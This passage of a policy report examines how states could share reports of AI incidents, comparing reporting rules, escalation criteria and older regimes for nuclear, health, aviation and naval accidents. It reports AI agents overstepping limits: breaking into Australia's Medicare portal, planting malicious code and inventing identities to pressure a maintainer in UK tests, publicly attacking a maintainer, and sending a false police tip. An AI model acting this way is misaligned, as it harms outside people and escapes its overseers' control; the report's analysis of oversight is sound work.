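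Compared with the illustrative clauses, the declaration makes a useful start on a definition. It refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and to "other material precursor signals of serious harm", so the intended exchange is not limited to harm that has already occurred. It also allows new signatories, but it has no reporting deadline, no list of what a report should contain, no rules on how recipients may use reports, and no review date. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and Diario Huarpe notes that no international authority could order a company to suspend a model.

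CeSIA, the French group that said the declaration lacked teeth, had already argued against voluntary commitments in an earlier newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. It predicted that companies would abandon, circumvent or ignore such commitments. CeSIA wants an international body like the IAEA to set common red lines and verify that everyone observes them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

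Martin-Bariteau's point is easier to act on because an IAEA for AI would need the agreement of the United States and China. Without waiting for either government, the Paris signatories could appoint officials to receive reports, set a date for a common classification and publish which companies had admitted evaluators. These steps would not make the declaration binding, but they would let outsiders see who was keeping their promises.

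### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Trade negotiators have already tried building an agreement from modules. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore has 16 modules. Some cover subjects such as data, digital identities and emerging technologies, while others set up shared arrangements for the whole agreement, such as a joint committee and dispute settlement. The three governments started talks in May 2019 and signed the agreement in June 2020. It took effect between New Zealand and Singapore in January 2021, about 20 months after talks began.

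DEPA's modular structure makes it easier for governments outside the agreement to copy a module into another agreement or use one as a guide for their own laws. A state that joins, however, must accept the whole agreement and cannot choose among the modules.

The AI provision is Article 8.2, in the module on emerging trends and technologies. Under it, the parties "shall endeavour to promote" frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, and to take account of international principles such as transparency and fairness. The article does not require anyone to report incidents or give testers access, so a government that wanted a clause on either would have to write its own.

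South Korea joined in 2024. China applied in November 2021 and was still negotiating three years later, much longer than the founders took to write the agreement. Singapore has since concluded digital economy agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea that also contain articles on AI. This is some evidence that governments reuse provisions, but because Singapore was a party each time, it shows one government repeating its approach with new partners rather than clauses spreading among states that did not help draft them.

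DEPA is a binding treaty with a dispute process that can end in arbitration, but its parties excluded the articles on non-discriminatory treatment of digital products, encryption, cross-border data flows and the location of computing facilities from that process. Rulings on those subjects could have been among the most damaging to a government. The AI article remains subject to dispute settlement, but it only requires parties to "endeavour", and a failure to do so would be hard to prove. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect the same pressure. States may agree only to firm duties that nobody can enforce or to enforceable duties that are weak, and a reporting agreement would need duties that are both firm and enforceable.

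### The case for smaller agreements

Supporters of smaller agreements expect them to be faster. The Just Security commentary, written after the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, makes one of the more specific proposals, a standing Rapid Response Network of national AI safety institutes. The members would be Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. They would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border.

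Alongside the network, major economies would conclude notification agreements with one another, which the commentary compares to nuclear hotlines. These agreements would need no new treaty body and could start within months. When a regulator in one country identified a systemic harm, its counterparts elsewhere would have a legal duty to respond "within their domestic capabilities". That wording allows for differences between national laws, but it could also let a state do nothing, so the agreements could set a minimum response that every signatory can manage. The existing international network of AI safety institutes would organise the work, and the OECD's AI principles would help members recognise one another's safety assessments.

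The proposal is attractive because it uses existing institutions, but an agreement is hard to make both binding and ready within months. Governments could start under a memorandum almost immediately, but a legal duty would often require ratification, and some members would also need new domestic laws to get the information from companies. A network that includes both the United States and China from the start has the coverage that reporting needs, but it is not a group of like-minded states, and rivalry between the two could slow it as it slowed their own channel.

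Grok also does little to show the need for a network built around fast notice, because governments from Malaysia to France reacted quickly, though separately. The minimum response duty is therefore the part of the proposal most relevant to Grok, but if every member must be able to meet it under current law, it may require little more than acknowledging the notice and naming an official. The 48-hour exchange would be much more useful after the theft of a model's weights, which other governments may not otherwise know about.

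The second argument for small groups is trust. A government can decide more easily whether to confide in one partner than in 150, and the Canada–France security agreement suggests that states set up protected exchanges pair by pair. Small agreements also require less uniformity. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models differently, according to Libnanews. Two governments that regulate AI differently can still share test results if each understands how the other obtained them.

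Smaller agreements should also be easier to revise. Two governments can replace an annex by exchanging letters when a new kind of incident appears or a test stops working. If a definition turns out badly, it affects only that agreement's members, and others can avoid the mistake. These benefits depend, however, on somebody reviewing the agreements and on members of related agreements telling each other what they have changed.

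Finally, a narrow text may attract a state that would reject a broad one. Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that the ten will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The US evidently does not object to multilateral AI texts when it leads the group and the subject serves its economic interests. Protecting supply chains burdens American developers less than admitting foreign testers would, so the declaration is weak evidence that the US would accept an access clause. It is somewhat better evidence about where to propose one, since the UK and Japan belong to this group and are also on the longer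 list of Paris signatories.

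## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Every reporting agreement, whether between two states or 150, needs a rule for which events its members must report. Before a reporting deadline has any effect, someone has to detect an event, decide that it counts as an incident and judge it serious enough to report. The authority that receives the report must then decide whether other countries need to know. A failure at any of these steps can stop a warning, so two states could share a definition of an incident and still learn little from each other.

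### Detecting an event

Deadlines usually run from discovery, and companies have sometimes been slow to discover what their own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have done. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its health portal 84 days after it happened. A 24-hour deadline would not have shortened the first delay, but it might have shortened the second, depending on when OpenAI found out.

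Part of the difficulty is technical. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop of more than 400 people warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. An AI system may also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators can struggle to reproduce an incident. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a matching duty to keep logs, or companies may have little to report.

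Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers, who usually see a hazard first, have the least incentive to disclose it. But national intelligence, journalism and media audits uncovered some of the Russian influence campaigns in the team's sample, and the team concludes that even pooling every developer's data would not have revealed them. Governments should therefore be able to start a report without waiting for a company.

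### Definitions and deadlines

The definition of an incident determines whether someone who detects an event must report it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions in 2024 and a common reporting framework in 2025. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, while developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, contains that state's rules. New York's RAISE Act takes its reporting rules from the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

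The newest definition comes from three US agencies: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 16 October 2026 they published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the terms.

| Rule | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Who reports, and by when |
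|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and framework | An incident harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. | For an incident, yes. For a hazard, no. | No duty. The framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident. |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. | Yes, though a breach of rights is enough | Providers of high-risk systems, within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
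| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | Usually | Developers that signed, within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception | Frontier developers, within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
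| New York, RAISE Act | The same four categories as California | Yes, except for deception | Frontier developers, within 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks. Takes effect on 1 January 2027. |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of oversight. A near miss presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. | No | Voluntary |

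Reporting rules differ mainly in whether someone must already have been harmed. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intruder had copied the weights but not yet used them, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state. The European Code comes closer to covering the theft itself, but developers choose whether to sign it.

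Gomez and colleagues also criticise California's severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below it. The criticism is fair, but the statute requires harm on that scale for only one of its four categories of reportable incident. A single injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control.

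The EU's categories are broader but harder to apply. Developers have no agreed measure of "serious harm to a person's health". To use the category on fundamental rights, they must work out which EU laws qualify and what would breach each one. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, offer examples, such as thresholds of 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states. Such thresholds would suit a service failure better than the theft of a model, which may affect nobody for months.

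New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's and harder to postpone. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay its report by putting off that determination. An international clause should copy this wording.

The American agencies' definition does not require harm, but it covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an agent follows commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. The Mitiga executive considers this a blind spot. Such an attack may still be reportable under ordinary cybersecurity rules, so the gap in coverage may be small. The greater difficulty is that an operator would have to find out why an agent misbehaved before knowing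 which definition applied. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because investigators can rarely establish it at the start.

NIST may divide its general guidance in a similar way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Separating them would help investigators, but a first notice to another country should be the same for both kinds of incident, since the recipient may need to protect its systems before anyone knows the cause.

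### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The US government took a firmer position on reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and its agents' sham visa applications to the State Department. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that every AI developer must report security breaches immediately and that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

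The statement does not appear to be legally binding on its own. Press accounts cite no statute or regulation behind the duty, and Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has said that mandatory reporting is still under discussion. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that President Trump created the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton said on 17 October that a process for reporting incidents was a central priority.

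Companies may comply anyway, since few would want a public dispute with the White House. But a foreign government negotiating with the United States should not treat the statement as a reporting law.

### Deciding when another country needs to know

Most national reports will matter little abroad, so an agreement also needs criteria for deciding which ones to escalate. Gomez and colleagues have produced one of the few detailed proposals, which they assessed against the rules in force in April 2026. They started with 27 possible considerations drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and the rules of older fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. To be kept, a consideration had to be relevant to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and be usable with the information officials would realistically have. The team kept nine, merged nine into others and dropped nine, including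 the sector affected and the system's level of autonomy.

The survivors make eight criteria, because the type and severity of harm are two halves of the fifth. An assessor takes them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
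4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in another?
8. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

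If the answer to the third question is yes, the assessor escalates the incident immediately, even without proof of harm, much as international health rules require states to report a single case of smallpox. The assessor also escalates incidents that cause severe harm across borders. A near miss under the last criterion leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support. The assessor discards events that meet none of these conditions.

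The team tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code triggered escalation immediately. An alleged ricin plot in India did not, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The framework discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the attack. A government would surely want that warning, though such warnings may belong in an agreement on police cooperation instead.

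The results for less tangible harms are weaker than the score suggests. The paper counts both the Grok images and psychological harm among chatbot users as successful escalations, although it reports that neither reached level 4 on the numerical scale in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no method for combining scores across categories. The escalations therefore seem to have depended on the assessors' judgement as much as on the criteria.

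Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and did the classifying themselves. They accept that other assessors might have decided differently, and they recommend exercises involving several organisations. They classified only ten incidents, most of them prominent, so their results cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce among thousands of minor reports. A government that receives too many trivial alerts from other states may stop reading them carefully.

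### Incidents without a single system at fault

Most of the rules suit cases in which a single system from one company fails at an identifiable time. In one of the ten incidents, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it used, so it was impossible to tell which company should have reported the incident.

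A Russian network of more than 280 websites spread disinformation meant to enter AI training data. Ten major chatbots later repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Each developer might see a few wrong answers in its own product and conclude that nothing serious had happened. DORA handles a similar problem in finance by making firms combine incidents with the same root cause. An AI agreement would need to have the authorities that receive the reports combine them, because related incidents may be spread across competing companies in several countries.

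The OECD's definition covers "one or more" AI systems and the American agencies' covers "one or more" agents, so both can cover harm that several agents cause together. But they leave open who must report it. The simplest solution is to require each company that learns of the event to report it, even if this produces some duplicate reports.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If companies had to report every such condition, they would always be reporting, and the reports would soon become routine. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously and report unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible, but nobody yet has the shared baselines it requires. Until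 those exist, states would do better to exchange periodic statistics on these harms and reserve urgent notices for distinct events.

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July show how much the reporting rules differ. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at people and software projects outside the test. One agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and invented false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

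The institute had removed protections to measure what the agents could do, so the rate of about 8% does not apply to products on sale. Other governments would still want to know about the behaviour, because agents with similar abilities may be running elsewhere.

| Rule | Would it require a report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | No, though the event is a hazard | The malicious code could plausibly have caused harm |
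| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | There was no serious harm, and these were test agents, not high-risk products on the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | The attempted attack failed, so it is unlikely to count as a serious breach |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody died or was injured, and the known deception targeted a maintainer, not the developer |
| RAISE Act | No | The definition is the same as California's, and the law is not yet in force |
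| NIST, NSA and CISA | No, but they would encourage one | Agents exceeded the limits of their task without instruction |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Probably an alert, if states adopted it | The near miss revealed a weakness relevant to other countries |

None of the binding rules would have led to a report. The American agencies' definition fits best, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* confirms that they wrote it particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. But following it is voluntary, and the agencies published it three months after the tests.

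The case also shows that definitions of an incident differ. Because nobody was hurt, the tests produced a near miss in the usual sense and no incidents under the OECD's definition. Under the American definition, the attempt to insert malicious code is a full control incident, and the other runs may be as well if their actions were "significant". Two governments using these different definitions could exchange annual totals and reach opposite conclusions about the same tests.

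The alert in the table is also debatable. If an assessor decided that the developers had lost control of their models, the third criterion would require immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues assigned an alert to the similar case of the agent that attacked a maintainer, which suggests they would do the same here. However, the institute was operating the agents in July, and the criterion refers to control by the developer, so states would need to decide whose control counts.

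California and New York also place reporting duties on developers, but in this case the tester had the first evidence. An agreement that gives foreign institutes access to models should therefore require those institutes to report what happens during their tests. Both states exclude deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion is reasonable for tests in a sealed environment, which endanger nobody, but it should not extend to agents that reach real people and systems.

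### What form a shared definition needs

States can use a common reporting format without a treaty, since any government can already adopt the OECD's framework. Participants at the NIST workshop asked for common formats and consistent terms. A standard form would let an official in Tokyo compare a British report with an American one. For near misses, the Eurasia Review article proposes recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects. But even if every government had used the same form in July, no binding rule in the table would have required anyone to fill it in.

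Definitions can spread without a treaty. New York copied California's four categories almost word for word, including their gaps, such as the one for stolen weights. But it chose a different deadline, so companies will still have to follow two sets of rules. Copying makes laws more alike, but it doesn't ensure that the definition is good or that the laws will change together.

New York partly addresses the problem of duplicate rules by letting its regulator designate federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. Developers can then comply by following the federal rules. Governments could do the same for foreign reporting rules, but they would need to agree on what counts as equivalent, which again requires a shared definition.

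For now, the best way to set reporting requirements is a model clause that states put into their agreements with one another and into national law. The clause should list a few events that must always be reported, even if no one has been harmed: theft of a frontier model's weights, substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, and unauthorised actions by an AI agent against outside people or systems. Numerical thresholds and technical terms can go in an annex. National law would make the clause binding on companies, while a memorandum between governments could be enough to begin with.

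A comprehensive treaty would keep the wording uniform, but the definition of a control incident dates only from October 2026, and the most detailed escalation criteria have been tested once, on ten cases. Fixing either in a text that takes years to amend would be a mistake. The Paris signatories, who have so far only recognised the value of aligning their classifications, could adopt a provisional clause now and check which incidents from the July tests it would cover. If it still wouldn't require a report of the attempt to plant malicious code, they should change the wording.

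## Sending incident reports from one country to another

News of a reportable event normally has to pass from the developer to its home state, and then to the affected state. A developer with no legal duty to report may keep quiet, especially if it fears a fine or a lawsuit. The home state may withhold the report because it expects blame for the harm, or classify it to protect a company's secrets. If the affected state has not named anyone to receive such reports, a warning can go unread.

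### The Medicare breach

Australia had this last problem in September 2026. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

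| Date in Australia | Event | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 days |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | About 36 hours |
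| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 days |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 5 days |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the released documents and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* date it to June.

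The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, which it found by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australia's systems also failed to detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will ask why. A reporting duty would not have shortened those 54 days. It could have shortened the next 29, since a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have expired on 15 August. But no US federal law required a report, and California's law would not have covered a breach that injured nobody.

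OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency. The published timeline up to 19 September records no message from the US government, through which such a report would normally go. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Services Australia treated it as one. Its staff tested the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and began repairs, which was competent work on the problem as described. They did not contact the AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked whether they had. According to KBIA, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. If OpenAI had emailed a staffed contact point and said in the first line that an AI agent had broken in without instruction, it would probably have saved most of the nine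 days.

Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice, and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A government is entitled to investigate an intrusion into its systems, but Australia had not detected this one, and OpenAI had volunteered the information, including the flaw its agent had used. Another company that finds a similar breach in its logs may conclude that silence is safer. Australia could reduce that temptation by promising leniency only to companies that report promptly, which OpenAI did not do.

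The recipient also had reasons for secrecy. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would publish before the government was ready, because the company had just announced that it would disclose some incidents within six business days and others within 12. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Needing time to repair a portal is a good reason for a short silence, but other governments with similar portals also needed the warning, and an agreement between only the two parties would not have given it to them.

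### Reporting rules in other fields

States had rules for telling each other about accidents in nuclear power, public health, aviation and Cold War naval operations before they had them for AI. The table lists the duties as their texts define them.

| Rules | Members | Duty to report | Protection of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Open to all states | The state with the accident notifies states that may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith" | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
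| International Health Regulations (2005) | 196 states | A state notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency | WHO generally withholds it from other states until certain conditions are met, such as a declared emergency |
| Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1951) | 193 states | The state where an accident occurs notifies the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, "with a minimum of delay" | Investigators do not apportion blame, and sensitive records such as cockpit recordings have special protection |
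| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | 2 states | Each navy gives the other information on collisions and other incidents, with no deadline | None in the text, but the navies kept their talks out of the news |

GCSP recommends reporting AI incidents within about 72 hours and claims that this would match existing practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. None of these texts sets a 72-hour limit. GCSP also says that those industries did not wait for treaties, but a treaty created the general duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident.

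Each of these texts covers a single field, so their record is better evidence about the effect of membership than about whether one text should cover many fields.

### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not admit the accident until 28 April, after workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, had detected the fallout that day. That September, states concluded a convention that requires members to report the nature, time and place of an accident, and then to keep sending what they learn about the release and the weather. Each member must also name a contact point that is available at all times. Australia's experience suggests that AI agreements should copy at least the contact-point rule, which takes little effort to follow.

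The convention does not penalise governments that fail to report. A government still has some incentive to report because it may need foreign help, which a companion treaty on assistance covers, and because neighbouring countries will probably detect a large release anyway. The theft of a model's weights leaves no such trace abroad, so an AI agreement could not rely on the same pressure to report.

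Too few serious accidents have happened since 1986 to test the convention well. After an earthquake damaged the Fukushima plant in March 2011, the IAEA heard about the earthquake from its own seismic safety centre and contacted the Japanese authorities. Japan at first supplied so little information that the agency's director general flew to Tokyo to ask for more.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, but no state reported a release. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that the complex was the source. The convention covers only releases that could matter for radiological safety in another state, and the concentrations in Europe were too low to endanger health. Even if the scientists are right, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report. An AI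 agreement that requires notice only of incidents "significant" to another country would let home states make the same argument.

### Disease outbreaks

The health regulations make the decision to report more mechanical. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread across borders, and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. If they answer yes to any two, they must notify WHO. A few diseases always require a report.

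WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. It asks the government concerned to verify the report, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough.

This system gave the world its first warning of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January and received details on 3 January, later than the regulations allow for a first reply. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had requested, concluded in 2021 that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It also found that WHO could have declared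 an emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did. The panel recommended that WHO be able to publish outbreak information without a government's prior approval.

A separate review of the regulations found that the prospect of travel and trade restrictions discouraged governments from reporting. South Africa's experience supports that finding. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant and reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The regulations ask governments to justify such measures to WHO, but WHO cannot force governments to withdraw them.

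An AI agreement could set up a similar office to receive reports from researchers, journalists and companies and ask the home state to confirm them. After the Medicare breach, such an office would have had nothing to follow up until someone outside OpenAI noticed, so it would be most useful for harm that is already visible. As with Omicron, other countries' reactions could also discourage reporting. If a government reports a fault in a model and other countries ban the developer's products, that government may be slower to report the next fault.

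### Aircraft accidents

Annex 13 gives governments a better reason to report. The state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, but the states that designed and built the aircraft may appoint representatives and examine the wreckage and other evidence. They learn whether other aircraft have the same fault. The investigating state, which may have little technical expertise, gets help from the people who know the aircraft best.

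The Lion Air crash of October 2018 shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. American investigators joined the Indonesian inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX, and within nine days of the crash the US aviation regulator had ordered operators to give pilots new instructions. Indonesia published its final report within a year. However, the instructions did not prevent a second 737 MAX from crashing in Ethiopia in March 2019, and Ethiopia took almost four years to publish its final report.

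Many final reports are late or never published. Under Annex 13, states should publish them within 12 months if possible. The airlines' trade body, IATA, said in 2023 that only 96 of the 214 accident investigations of the previous five years had met the convention's reporting requirements, and that investigators had published 31 reports within a year. Political interests can also slow an investigation. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 but did not have the flight recorders read until that July. States seem to send the first notice of a crash, which is hard to hide, more reliably than they publish findings that may embarrass them.

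In aviation, the affected state usually knows about an accident first and tells the state where the manufacturer is based. With AI, the developer's home state may know first. Annex 8, on airworthiness, is a closer parallel. It requires the state where an aircraft was designed to send essential safety information to every state that has reported having the aircraft on its register. Under an equivalent AI rule, governments could list the models their hospitals and ministries rely on, and each developer's home state would have to warn them of serious faults. This would not have helped Australia in June, because the agent that entered its portal was internal.

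Aviation also has the most developed rules on punishment. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, so courts and regulators must deal with blame separately. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty, except for accidents, crimes and repeat offenders. An AI agreement could similarly rule out fines based on a company's own report, provided the intrusion was unintended and the company reported it by the deadline.

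### Incidents at Sea and the US–China channel

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed one another throughout the 1960s. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their navies to keep clear of each other's formations, refrain from simulated attacks and announce dangerous exercises in advance. The navies exchanged information on incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, which carried out some of the most secret operations.

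Each navy had a reason to cooperate, because it could complain about the other's captains only if it was willing to hear complaints about its own. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged in 1985 that the agreement had helped to reduce serious incidents, and he attributed part of its success to professional meetings held without publicity. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement didn't stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea.

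The US–China channel for AI incidents could serve a similar purpose. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack, so each has a selfish reason to report its own accidents. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the system needs only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

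On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent disclosed the American proposal for a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

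Experts expect different thresholds for reporting. Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected reports to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's would be more useful for preventing misunderstandings, since a state may suspect an attack before it has suffered any damage.

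A direct line also depends on officials answering it. The Straits Times reports that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. Military officials from the two countries met twice in November, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because of disagreements within the US administration. Regular meetings may still be worthwhile because they give officials some practice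 dealing with one another before an emergency.

### What the November talks produced

The two governments had the right subjects to discuss. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the negotiations, 玉渊谭天 expected the November dialogue to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. 玉渊谭天 also wanted consequences for a government that failed to report, which even the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not include.

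Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November, but they settled none of this in public. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that he gave no details of their content or timing.

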